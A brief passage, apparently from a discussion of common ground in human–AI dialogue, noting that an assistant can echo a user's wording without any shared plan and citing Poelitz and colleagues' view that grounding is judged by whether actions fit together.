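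An assistant may use the name smoothly without having such a record. Poelitz and colleagues point out that a model can come to share a user's wording just by repeating what is in the text, without any shared plan or goal. They therefore judge common ground by whether the two partners' actions fit together.
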